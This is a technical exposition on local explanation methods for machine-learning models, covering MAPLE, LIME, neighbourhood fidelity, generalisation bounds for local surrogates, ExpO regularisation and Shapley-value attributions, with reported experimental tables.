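Plumb and colleagues point out that a useless explanation can get a perfect score on this test. Let g_x return the constant f(x) for every input, with all its coefficients zero. Its error at x is zero, but it gives no reason for the prediction. Their alternative tests the surrogate at other inputs x′, drawn from a distribution p_x centred on x:

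E_{x, x′∼p_x}[loss(g_x(x′), f(x′))].

They call this the causal local metric, because each test changes an input and observes how the model responds. It is also called neighbourhood fidelity, and lower values are better.

The linear case shows what the metric rewards. Suppose f has slopes a, the surrogate has slopes b, and each feature of x′ varies independently around x with standard deviation σ. With squared loss, the expected error is

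(g_x(x) − f(x))² + σ²‖a − b‖².

The first term is the surrogate's error at x, and the second is the error in its slopes. For the constant explanation, the first term is zero and the second is σ²‖a‖², which grows with the size of the model's slopes.

When σ is small, though, the penalty for wrong slopes is also small. If the features are independent with variance 1, a linear model whose output also has variance 1 has slopes with ‖a‖ = 1. The constant explanation then has a root mean squared error of σ, or 0.1 when σ = 0.1. A surrogate with perfect slopes that misses f(x) by 0.15 would score worse. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting the constant explanation's score alongside the others.

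*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind by measuring whether a surrogate improves on a reference predictor. In one experiment, the surrogate scored markedly worse near the explained input than over the whole neighbourhood. Most of the sampled inputs lay farther away, where the surrogate happened to agree better with the model.

### The 2018 experiments

Plumb and colleagues tested MAPLE on eight datasets from UCI, a public repository, with between 392 and 2,214 rows. They used half of each dataset for training and a quarter each for validation and testing, and rescaled every variable to have variance 1. The first experiment measured MAPLE's accuracy as a predictor, using either a random forest or boosted trees, which are trees grown one after another to correct the remaining errors. These are root mean squared errors, averaged over 50 trials:

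| Dataset | Rows | Features | Linear model | Forest | MAPLE with forest | Boosted trees | MAPLE with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 392 | 8 | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.381 | 0.392 | 0.377 |
| Communities | 1,993 | 103 | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.712 |
| Crimes | 2,214 | 103 | 0.327 | 1.012 | 0.331 | 0.968 | 0.295 |
| Day | 731 | 15 | 0 | 0.204 | <0.001 | 0.104 | <0.001 |
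| Happiness | 578 | 8 | 0.001 | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.344 | 0.001 |
| Housing | 506 | 12 | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.419 | 0.395 | 0.404 |
| Music | 1,059 | 70 | 0.935 | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.658 | 0.849 |
| Winequality-red | 1,599 | 12 | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.779 |

Plumb and colleagues conclude that MAPLE is at least as accurate as the tree ensembles on every dataset except Music. Its largest gains are on Crimes, Day and Happiness, where a plain linear model does about as well as MAPLE. Trees approximate a straight line with many small steps, so a method that fits lines has an easy advantage on these datasets. Autompgs, Communities and Housing are better evidence for combining a forest with local linear models, because MAPLE with a forest beats both the forest and the plain linear model there.

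Feature selection helped most on the datasets with many features. SILO with a forest had an error of 0.531 on Crimes and 0.881 on Music, compared with MAPLE's 0.331 and 0.764. On Autompgs and Housing, SILO, which does no feature selection, did slightly better than MAPLE.

The next two experiments measured neighbourhood fidelity at σ = 0.1, with five nearby inputs for each test point and 25 trials. In the first, MAPLE's local functions and LIME both explained MAPLE's predictions. In the second, both methods explained a support vector regression, a smooth nonlinear model that they could only query. The table also gives the average number of features that MAPLE with a forest selected when it was used as a predictor.

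| Dataset | Features selected | LIME explaining MAPLE | MAPLE explaining itself | LIME explaining SVR | MAPLE explaining SVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 6.4 of 8 | 0.178 | 0.042 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Communities | 54.1 of 103 | 0.409 | 0.130 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 20.3 of 103 | 0.276 | 0.047 | 0.183 | 0.232 |
| Day | 2.5 of 15 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Happiness | 7.7 of 8 | 0.050 | <0.001 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
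| Housing | 10.0 of 12 | 0.238 | 0.070 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
| Music | 5.6 of 70 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Winequality-red | 7.1 of 12 | 0.149 | 0.060 | 0.295 | 0.204 |

MAPLE had the lower error on the support vector model for every dataset but Crimes, one of the eight, where the difference was not statistically significant. All of MAPLE's errors in the last column are above 0.1, the error a constant explanation would have on a linear model with slopes of norm 1. The support vector models may be steeper, but the experiments did not include the constant explanation, so we can't tell whether either method would have beaten it.

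Some of these explanations are also long. A sum of 54 terms is hard to work through by hand, so MAPLE's explanations on the Communities dataset hardly meet Plumb and colleagues' own standard of human simulatability.

At a wider neighbourhood, σ = 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red, while LIME was significantly better on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three datasets with the most features. Plumb and colleagues consider 0.25 unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions. Along any one feature, 95 per cent of the samples fall within a band about a sixth as wide as the typical range, but with 103 features nearly every sample falls outside that band on at least one feature.

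The test inputs may also have favoured LIME. They vary every feature independently, as LIME's samples do, whereas MAPLE learns only from combinations that occur in the data. With 103 correlated features, independent noise soon produces combinations unlike any training point. If this explains LIME's advantage, the advantage comes from predicting the model better on off-manifold inputs, which matters to only some users.

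### Detecting steps from the weights

A forest that imitates the lender with the £40,000 threshold splits at that income. For an applicant on £38,000, all the weight therefore goes to people earning less than £40,000, and the income coefficient is zero. The coefficient would also be zero if the model ignored income, so Plumb and colleagues use the weights to tell the two cases apart.

They first plot the incomes of the heavily weighted training points. If the model changes smoothly with income, these points should lie on both sides of the applicant. Near a step, they lie mostly on one side. In this example, they stretch well below £38,000 but stop at £40,000. If the plot looks balanced, they then move the income through its whole range, filling in the other features with plausible values, and plot the weighted points at each stage. Around a step, these points change abruptly, so applicants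 on £39,000 and £41,000 have entirely different neighbours.

To test these checks, Plumb and colleagues generated 200 points with five features between 0 and 1, where only the first feature affected the output. They fitted a forest, trained MAPLE on the forest's predictions, and tracked the 20 training points with the largest weights as the first feature moved from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

- **Straight line:** the heaviest points were roughly centred on the input and moved smoothly with it, except near the ends of the range.
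- **Step function:** they covered wide ranges, often off-centre, and changed abruptly at each step.
- **Steep but smooth curve:** they formed two wide ranges on the flat parts, with a narrow one at the transition.

For features with no effect on the output, the heaviest points were spread like the data as a whole.

A plot can be lopsided without a step. The weights were off-centre near the ends of the range even for a straight line, because there were no points beyond them. Real incomes are also unevenly distributed, which could tilt the weights in the same way. Abrupt jumps are better evidence of a step, and they also show where the threshold lies.

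### Matching stored explanations to new inputs

An organisation may prefer to reuse a small set of explanations that its staff have studied. It then has to decide which one fits a new applicant, but LIME's coefficients come without a description of where they apply.

MAPLE stores a local training distribution with each explanation, and Plumb and colleagues propose checking how likely the new applicant is under each distribution. If one explanation clearly fits best, the organisation uses it. If the applicant is improbable under all of them, none should apply, and if several fit about equally well, any of those may be suitable. Each distribution gives weight only to a finite set of training points, so an implementation would have to smooth the weights or use a related measure, such as how often the new applicant shares a leaf with the one originally explained. The 2018 experiments did not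 test this proposal.

### The reviews and later comparisons

The conference reviewers of Plumb and colleagues' paper liked the combination of methods but found gaps in the evidence. One recommended only marginal acceptance, mainly because the datasets were small. The same reviewer noted that the paper had no theoretical guarantees and showed its step-detection plots only on simulated data. The method also seemed inefficient to this reviewer because it required a new regression for every input. Another reviewer doubted that a fidelity score alone would convince users that the explanations were interpretable.

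The reviewers also asked how much DStump contributed. The accuracy experiment compared MAPLE with SILO, but the fidelity experiments did not. Plumb and colleagues replied that SILO would use many more features, which would make its explanations more complex. This is a reason to prefer MAPLE's explanations, but it does not show whether feature selection makes them more faithful.

A later comparison gives a partial answer. *LIMIS* introduces a rival method that trains a neural network to choose the training points for each local fit, and tests it against LIME, SILO and MAPLE on larger datasets. These are the average absolute errors at inputs near the explained ones, for two programs that fit boosted trees:

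| Dataset and model | LIME | SILO | MAPLE | LIMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, XGBoost | 6.87 | 2.37 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Blog, LightGBM | 8.23 | 3.12 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| Facebook, XGBoost | 32.82 | 19.82 | 8.19 | 6.53 |
| Facebook, LightGBM | 34.85 | 30.60 | 31.32 | 8.25 |

Adding DStump to SILO cut the error by more than half in three of the four cases and made no useful difference in the fourth. On classification tasks, where the surrogates were small decision trees instead of linear functions, SILO and MAPLE performed almost equally well.

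MAPLE also failed on the Facebook data, which has 600,000 rows. *LIMIS* reports a score that is 1 for a perfect match with the model and 0 for a surrogate no better than always predicting the average output. MAPLE scored 0.68 for XGBoost, but −3.23 for LightGBM, −0.17 for a neural network and −1.08 for a random forest. LIME scored between 0.18 and 0.25 on all four. For LightGBM, MAPLE had a slightly lower average absolute error than LIME but a far worse score. The score squares the errors, so a few very large errors probably caused this difference.

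*LIMIS* also tests models that switch between two formulas depending on a feature that appears in neither. SILO and MAPLE had trouble finding the boundary between the formulas. If both formulas give the same average output, a first split on the switching feature does not reduce the variance, so the trees are unlikely to use it. DStump misses interactions for the same reason.

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023) compared MAPLE with LIME, SHAP and their own method, BELLA, on 12 datasets of up to 21,262 rows. When the methods explained a neural network, MAPLE's normalised error averaged 0.02, against 0.05 for BELLA and 0.10 for LIME. MAPLE took about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per explanation and LIME took 1 to 22, so the time needed for repeated regressions is largely not a concern. But the error was measured at the explained input, where a constant equal to the network's output would score zero.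 LIME also had to use the same number of features as BELLA, while MAPLE could use nearly all the features. On a dataset about superconductors, MAPLE used all 81 features and BELLA about 14. MAPLE's coefficients also changed the most between similar inputs. Its robustness averaged 0.66, on a scale where 1 means identical explanations, compared with 0.75 for LIME and 0.85 for BELLA. In 2026, Koriche and colleagues also found that MAPLE consistently exceeded the feature limit in their tests and often failed to match f(x).

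Carmichael and Scheirer tested whether explanations attribute a model's output to the right features. They built models as sums of separate effects, so the true contribution of each effect was known. They estimated contributions from MAPLE and LIME by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. Across seven combinations of real dataset and model, MAPLE was less accurate than LIME in six, and SHAP was the most accurate in all seven. For a neural network trained on Boston house prices, MAPLE failed to detect the effect of a variable based on the proportion of Black residents, an effect that an audit for discrimination would look for.

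That omission is a serious failure, but the overall ranking partly reflects what the test measures. Suppose a feature contributes x² to the output. At x = 3 its contribution is 9 and its slope is 6. A perfect local surrogate would have a coefficient of 6, and multiplying that by the feature's value gives 18, twice the true contribution. A surrogate can therefore correctly describe how the model responds to small changes and still get the feature's share of the prediction wrong.

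## How well local explanations predict the model at unseen inputs

People use a local explanation to guess what the model would do with a slightly different input, so the surrogate has to match the model at inputs it wasn't fitted to. LIME can keep drawing new inputs until the surrogate's error on the sample is close to its error over the whole neighbourhood. MAPLE has only its fixed set of training points. The model can score more inputs, but a lender, for example, can't produce more real applicants on demand.

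A surrogate fitted to only a few nearby points can overfit, matching those points closely and the rest of the neighbourhood badly. Suppose the model is f(x) = x² and the neighbourhood is spread evenly from −1 to 1. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and has a mean squared error of 0.09. If only two training points fall in the neighbourhood, at 0.2 and 0.8, a line with slope 1 passes exactly through both, but its mean squared error over the neighbourhood is 0.67. At −0.8 it gives −0.96, where the model gives 0.64. Fitting to a few thousand fresh samples from the neighbourhood would give a line very close to the flat one.

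In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) studied when explanations fitted to a fixed sample stay accurate on new inputs. They proved one bound on the error of such explanations and another that relates how easily a model can be explained to how accurate its predictions are.

### Testing at real inputs

Let D be the distribution that the data come from, and N_x the neighbourhood of x. Neighbourhood fidelity tests the explanation of a real input x at a nearby input x′, which may be artificial. Li and colleagues swap the two roles. In mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, the real input x is the one tested, and the surrogate comes from the explanation of the nearby input x′:

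MNF = E_{x∼D, x′∼N_x}[(g_{x′}(x) − f(x))²].

Lower values are again better. The bounds require this version because its tested inputs follow the same distribution as new data. It may also be the better test for anyone interested only in realistic cases, since sampling the usual neighbourhood means adding independent noise to every feature, which often produces impossible cases. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* reports that 73 per cent of such samples, drawn around 250 people in US census data, broke a physical limit, such as the rule that capital gains can't be negative. The recorded gains and losses are mostly zero, and adding noise to two zeros makes at least one of them negative three times in four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better.

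A model's outputs at off-manifold inputs can be erratic, and a surrogate fitted to them may be wrong at real inputs. Li and colleagues give the example f(x) = x₁ − βx₁x₂² in a population where x₂ is always 0, so f(x) = x₁ for every real input. But if the neighbourhood adds noise of variance 1 to both features, the best linear fit gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 − β. With β = 5, the explanation says that raising x₁ by one lowers f by four, although it raises f by one for everyone in the population. A surrogate fitted only to real inputs has the correct coefficient, 1.

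Such a surrogate is fitted by a weighted regression on the data, much like MAPLE's, with each training point x_i weighted by the density of its own neighbourhood, evaluated at x′. Like MAPLE, it can't separate the wage from the payroll account in the running example. It can also explain rare inputs poorly. If x′ is a patient with an unusual condition, most of the weight may fall on patients some distance away with more common conditions, and the explanation will describe the model's behaviour on those patients instead.

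### Measuring overlap

How badly explanations overfit depends on how much data they share. Li and colleagues measure this with the disjointedness factor. For a sample S of m points, with p_i the density of the neighbourhood around point x_i, it is

ρ_S = ∫ √( (1/m) Σ_i p_i(x′)² ) dx′.

The integral is smallest when all the neighbourhoods are identical. The square root is then their common density, which integrates to 1. The integral is largest, at √m, when no two neighbourhoods overlap. At most one term of the sum is then non-zero at any x′, so the square root is p_i(x′)/√m within neighbourhood i, and each of the m neighbourhoods contributes 1/√m to the integral.

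Take m = 10,000, with each neighbourhood spread evenly over 1 per cent of the data. Relative to the data's own distribution, each has density 100 where it applies and 0 elsewhere. If every input lies in an equal number of neighbourhoods, that number is 100. The square root is then

√( (1/10,000) × 100 × 100² ) = 10

everywhere, so ρ_S = 10, out of a possible 100. More generally, neighbourhoods that each hold a fraction q of the data give 1/√q.

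The square of the factor is roughly a count of separate explanations. Splitting the data into 100 non-overlapping pieces and fitting a separate line in each would also multiply the complexity of a single line by about √100 = 10. MAPLE-style explanations differ at every input, so there are infinitely many of them, but the factor stays finite because neighbouring explanations rely on mostly the same points.

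### The two bounds

Both bounds use Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. We compute it by attaching random labels of +1 and −1 to the data and checking how well the best function in the class can match them. R_S is the complexity of the simple functions used as surrogates. For linear functions of limited steepness, R_S shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

The bound on explanations holds with high probability over the draw of the sample, for a fixed model f and for every possible set of local surrogates at once:

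MNF on new data ≤ MNF on the sample + O(ρ_S R_S ln m).

So if the surrogates fit the sample well and their neighbourhoods overlap enough, they will also fit new inputs well on average. When the neighbourhoods do not overlap at all, ρ_S = √m cancels the 1/√m in R_S, and the last term no longer shrinks as the sample grows.

The other bound concerns the model's error in predicting the true outcome y:

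E[(f(x) − y)²] ≤ 4 × (training error) + 2 × (MNF on new data) + 4 × (MNF on the sample) + O(Bρ_S R_S ln m),

where all outputs lie between −B and B. The complexity of the model class doesn't appear in it. If a model fits its training data, and simple functions imitate it closely over wide neighbourhoods, it must also predict new cases well, even if it is a neural network with millions of parameters. The bound also restricts how explainable a model that has memorised its data can be. A network that reproduces random training labels perfectly will still do badly on new ones, so the right-hand side has to be large. Either simple functions imitate the network poorly, or they succeed only in neighbourhoods too small to overlap.

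The proof of this second bound compares both the model's prediction a and the true outcome b with the surrogate's prediction c. Because (a − b)² ≤ 2(a − c)² + 2(c − b)², the model's test error is at most twice the mirrored error plus twice the surrogates' test error. A standard argument bounds the surrogates' test error by their training error plus a complexity term. Applying the same inequality to that training error produces the factors of 4.

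The hard part is handling the complexity of infinitely many surrogates. Li and colleagues treat them as one randomised function, which predicts at x by drawing a nearby x′ and using its surrogate. They then reverse the order and hold x′ fixed, which leaves a single simple function on a weighted dataset. The function's complexity grows with the square root of the sum of squared weights. Averaging over x′ turns these square roots into the integral that defines ρ_S.

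### The width of the neighbourhood

Narrow neighbourhoods keep the mirrored error on the sample small, because almost any smooth function is nearly linear at close range, but they push ρ_S towards √m. Wide neighbourhoods bring ρ_S down to 1, but a single linear function must then approximate the model over a large region. The bounds are informative only if some intermediate width keeps both terms small, and such a width exists only for models that are fairly simple locally.

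Part of this tension does not depend on sample size. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning the region to which it applies. A surrogate with less coverage can be simpler, more faithful or both. With unlimited queries, this would favour narrow neighbourhoods whenever the user accepts an explanation that applies only to a small region. Li and colleagues identify a further problem that affects only methods with a fixed sample, which is that narrowing the neighbourhood beyond some point makes the explanation less accurate even within it.

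### What the bounds leave open

The most important limit of both bounds is that they concern averages and guarantee nothing about a single input. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4 per cent of the tested cases can have a squared error of 0.25 or more, but the average does not show which cases those are. They could include an applicant with an unusual record.

The average error over a neighbourhood can also hide larger errors near its centre. In the experiment from *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, the surrogates' mean squared error was 0.109 close to the explained points, about twice the error of 0.054 over the whole neighbourhoods.

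The bound on explanations also requires separate data for the explanations, with the model and the neighbourhoods fixed before sampling S. MAPLE usually breaks this condition because its forest and regressions use the same points. MAPLE also doesn't minimise the mirrored error directly. Li and colleagues argue that fitting well at nearby training points keeps that error down indirectly, and they present their result as an indirect answer for MAPLE.

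The constants are large, too. In the full statement, the last term of the bound on explanations is 8Bρ_S R_S ln m, plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample. In the worked case above, outputs lie between −1 and 1, and slopes and inputs have length at most 1, so R_S is at most 0.01. The term comes to 8 × 10 × 0.01 × 9.2, or about 7.4. Squared error in this setting cannot exceed 4, so the bound is uninformative. With a million points and neighbourhoods that still hold 1 per cent of the data, the term falls to about 1.1. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error depends on width and sample size than for certifying a particular explainer. With many features, as in images, practical neighbourhoods barely overlap, and the bounds become trivial at any realistic sample size.

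### The UCI experiments

Li and colleagues tested whether a workable width exists in practice. They trained neural networks on several regression datasets from the UCI repository, with every feature scaled to variance 1. They fitted linear explanations by minimising the mirrored error on half of the held-out data and tested them on the other half. The neighbourhoods were normal distributions of varying width σ. They estimated ρ_S from ten samples per data point, which keeps the chance of an error above 0.5 to about 1 per cent.

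At suitable widths, ρ_S grew roughly as m^0.2, well below the m^0.5 growth at which the bound fails, and the mirrored error had not yet risen sharply. Since R_S shrinks as m^−0.5, the complexity term shrinks roughly as m^−0.3. Halving it takes about ten times as much data, instead of the four times as much needed if ρ_S were constant.

In most of the datasets, the gap between the error on the fitted half and the error on the tested half narrowed as the neighbourhoods widened. The error on the fitted half rose steadily with width, as expected. The error on the tested half fell over part of the range, so the narrowest neighbourhood was not the best choice even for accuracy close to the explained input.

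In an article of the same title for general readers, Nagarajan and Li (2021) put the workable width at around σ = 1, or one standard deviation of every feature. The main fidelity tests of MAPLE used 0.1. A neighbourhood as wide as σ = 1 covers a large part of the data, so a line fitted to it describes a broad trend more than the model's behaviour around one applicant. The encouraging growth rate therefore applies to explanations that are only loosely local.

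### Training models that are easier to explain

If a model bends too sharply for any line to follow, a better explainer won't help much, but whoever trains the model can make it smoother. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, do this with ExpO, short for explanation-based optimisation. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss ℓ, so that training minimises

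(1/N) Σ_i [ ℓ(f, x_i, y_i) + γP(f, x_i) ].

To compute the penalty P at a training input, ExpO draws k points around it, queries the model there, fits a linear function to the outputs and takes the mean squared error of the fit. The weight γ sets how much explainability counts relative to accuracy. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce both the prediction loss and the penalty, so ExpO works for any model trained by gradient descent, but not for one that the user can only query.

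With d features, computing each penalty takes on the order of d³ + d²k operations, plus the queries. The number of samples k has to exceed d, because otherwise the linear function fits the samples perfectly and the penalty is zero. MAPLE can overfit in the same way. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time, and its number of operations depends only on k.

The main tests compared neural networks trained with and without ExpO, using σ = 0.5 for the penalty and 0.1 for measuring fidelity. All figures are mean squared errors on test data, averaged over 20 trials:

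| Dataset | Prediction: normal | Prediction: ExpO | LIME fidelity: normal | LIME fidelity: ExpO | MAPLE fidelity: normal | MAPLE fidelity: ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.0015 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
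| Winequality-red | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.013 | 0.0028 |
| MSD (song release years) | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 | not run | not run |

LIME's error fell by between 28 and 92 per cent, while prediction error changed little and fell more often than it rose. MAPLE's explanations also improved, even though the penalty used normal noise, whereas MAPLE chooses its neighbourhoods from the data. On records of 9,104 hospital patients, Plumb and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting death was 83.4 per cent with ExpO and 83.0 per cent without, and LIME's error fell from about 0.18 to 0.05. The version of ExpO that needs less computation lowered accuracy to 82.0 per cent. Ordinary penalties on the size of a network's weights had almost no effect on fidelity, so the gains don't come from simplifying the network in some general way.

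These gains held at test inputs that the penalty had never covered. Plumb and colleagues (2019), in a workshop version of the paper, connect this to the model's variance within a neighbourhood. The error of the best local line lies between zero and that variance. If the variance is at most C everywhere and the model is chosen independently of n sampled inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the average error on those inputs and on new ones to C√(ln(1/δ)/2n), with probability 1 − δ. This result assumes the best line at each input, which LIME could approach with enough queries, so it doesn't cover overfitting to a fixed sample.

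A user study tested whether better fidelity helps people. Participants saw explanations of predicted house prices, with the feature names hidden, and changed one feature at a time until the price reached a target range. The 54 participants kept for analysis needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one. Of these participants, 28 found the explanations for the ExpO model more useful, 11 chose those for the normal model, and 15 had no preference. The models differed as well as the explanations, so participants may have needed fewer steps partly because a smoother model is easier to control.

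ExpO improves local explanations by changing the model they explain. In one housing example, LIME's coefficient for the share of lower-status residents went from −0.3 to −0.5, and its coefficient for property tax went from −0.3 to −0.1. Part of that change may reflect a better fit, but the retrained network is also a different function. A lender can deploy the retrained network and explain it more faithfully, but an auditor can't use it to explain an earlier model's decisions.

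Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, extend the idea to images with a different penalty. Adding the explanation's highest-ranked pixels to a blank image should quickly raise the predicted probability, and deleting them from the original should quickly lower it. A ranking has no useful gradient, so they replace the hard cut-off between kept and removed pixels with a smooth one and fine-tune the network on both the insertion and deletion scores. These scores were better than ExpO's on every dataset, and accuracy stayed high. Since they trained on the same measures they reported, a test with human users would be stronger evidence.

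A linear explanation can fit the model closely and still be long. If the model is a weighted sum of a hundred features, the explanation that fits it perfectly has a hundred terms. Plumb and colleagues saw fewer large coefficients in their housing examples. However, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) measures sparsity by how few features have to change to reverse a decision, and reports that logistic regressions and neural networks trained with ExpO's penalty did not give sparse explanations. *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (2023) penalises length directly, by training a collection of rules so that each prediction uses only a few of them.

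## Dividing a prediction among features: Shapley values and interactions

A local surrogate describes how a model's output changes near one input. An applicant with a score of 5 may instead want to know how much each feature contributed to those 5 points. Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of the same form in 1953, when he showed how to divide a joint profit among partners whose total earnings depend on which of them work together. To explain a prediction, we treat the features as the partners and the prediction as the profit.

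### Shapley's formula

The calculation needs an output for every combination of features, including combinations in which some features are absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. In its simplest form, absent features take their values from the reference input x′:

v(S) = f(z), where z_i = x_i if i is in S, and z_i = x′_i otherwise.

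Other versions average over the data instead, and Sarpong and Commey consider the value function often the most consequential choice in the method.

In the running example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂, the input is (1, 1, 1), and the reference input is (0, 0, 0). The value function is 0 for any set without the wage, 3 for a set with the wage but not the savings, and 5 for a set with both. Adding the payroll account to a set does not change its value.

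The features are added to the reference input one at a time, and each may change the score. If the wage comes before the savings, the wage adds 3 and the savings then add 2. If the savings come first, they add nothing and the wage adds 5. A feature's Shapley value is the average of the changes it makes to the score over all possible orders. Each of these two cases covers three of the six orders, so the Shapley values are 4 for the wage, 1 for the savings and 0 for the payroll account.

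For d features, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the marginal contribution of i, meaning the change in output when i joins S.

### The four axioms

People usually justify this formula by its properties, or axioms:

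- Completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the reference output. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Symmetry: if two features make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither, they get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature whose marginal contributions are all zero gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

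*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives ensembles as the natural example of why an explanation method should be linear. If a lender averages the scores of two models, the explanation of the average score should be the average of the two models' explanations.

Shapley's formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this by starting with simple value functions. For a group of features T, the function u_T(S) is 1 if S contains all of T and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the value, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. Completeness requires these amounts to sum to 1, which gives each member 1/|T|. Every value function is a constant plus a unique weighted sum of these simple functions, so linearity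 determines the attributions in all other cases.

For the running example the sum is

v = 3u_{wage} + 2u_{wage, savings}.

The wage gets all of the 3 and half of the 2, and the savings get the other half.

### Pure effects

The weights in this sum are useful in themselves. The weight of a group S is its pure effect m(S), the part of the prediction that the group produces together and no smaller group within it produces. We can calculate it directly from the value function:

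m(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |T|} v(T).

This formula is the Möbius transform. For the wage and savings, it gives 5 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 2. The Shapley value then takes a simpler form, in which each feature gets an equal share of every pure effect it takes part in:

φ_i = Σ_{S containing i} m(S) / |S|.

Statisticians arrived at the same decomposition through functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which expresses a function as the sum of a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) proves that the ANOVA terms, evaluated at x, are the pure effects of the corresponding value function. Each way of filling in absent features therefore has its own ANOVA decomposition.

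The size of an interaction also depends on the reference. Suppose we compare the applicant with the average of the data, (½, ½, ½), for which f gives 2. The pure effects are then 2 for the wage, 0.5 for the savings and 0.5 for the pair, which add up to the 3 points between the applicant's prediction and the reference. The interaction has fallen from 2 points to 0.5, although the model and the applicant are the same.

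When features are independent, the variances of the ANOVA terms add up to the variance of the output. The scores in the running example have a variance of 4.5, of which the wage term accounts for 4, the savings term for 0.25 and their interaction for 0.25. The wage and savings figures match the reductions from DStump's root splits, which do not capture the interaction.

### What the equal split hides

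The model 4x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, yet at (1, 1, 1) it has the same Shapley values as f, namely 4, 1 and 0. But an applicant with savings and no wage scores 1 under the additive model and 0 under f. A reader who sees only the Shapley values can't tell which model produced them.

Fumagalli and colleagues compare three measures of a feature's effect on a prediction. The pure effect is the change in the prediction when only that feature is added to the reference input, and the full effect is the change when only that feature is removed from the complete input. They call the Shapley value a partial effect because it includes only a share of each interaction involving the feature.

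| Measure | Wage | Savings | Payroll account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Full effect | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

A gap between the pure and full effects reveals that a feature interacts with others, but not with which ones. Interaction indices supply that information by giving numbers to groups as well as to single features. For two features i and j, they start from

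v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

which measures how much more the two features add to S together than they add separately. A positive value indicates that they reinforce each other, and a negative one that they overlap. An index then averages this quantity over the sets S, and the various indices differ in their weights.

Shapley interactions of order k assign an effect to each group of up to k features, and these effects still sum to the prediction. At order 1 they are the Shapley values, and at order d they are all the pure effects. In the running example, order 2 gives 3 for the wage, 0 for the savings and 2 for the pair, which is enough to reconstruct f on every combination of present and absent features. But ten features already have 55 effects up to order 2 and 1,023 in total, so someone has to decide how many interactions to include before the explanation becomes too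 long for a reader to absorb.

Fumagalli and colleagues applied these measures to a language model that scores film reviews from −1 for negative to 1 for positive. The model scored the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81, against a reference score of 0.54. The word "but" lowered the score on its own (a negative pure effect), yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". A list of Shapley values would have shown "but" only as a mildly positive word.

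They found a similar pattern when they divided up the variance of a model's predictions of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. They observed that LIME and several other methods all produce an explanation of the form

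g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_dz′_d,

where each z′_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then set out three properties for such an explanation:

- Local accuracy: g equals the model's output at the explained input. With φ₀ = v(∅), this is completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the explained input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every set, its attribution doesn't fall.

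Lundberg and Lee's theorem states that, once we fix how to fill in absent features, Shapley values are the only attributions with all three properties. It relies on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, which also assumes symmetry. Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency already implies symmetry.

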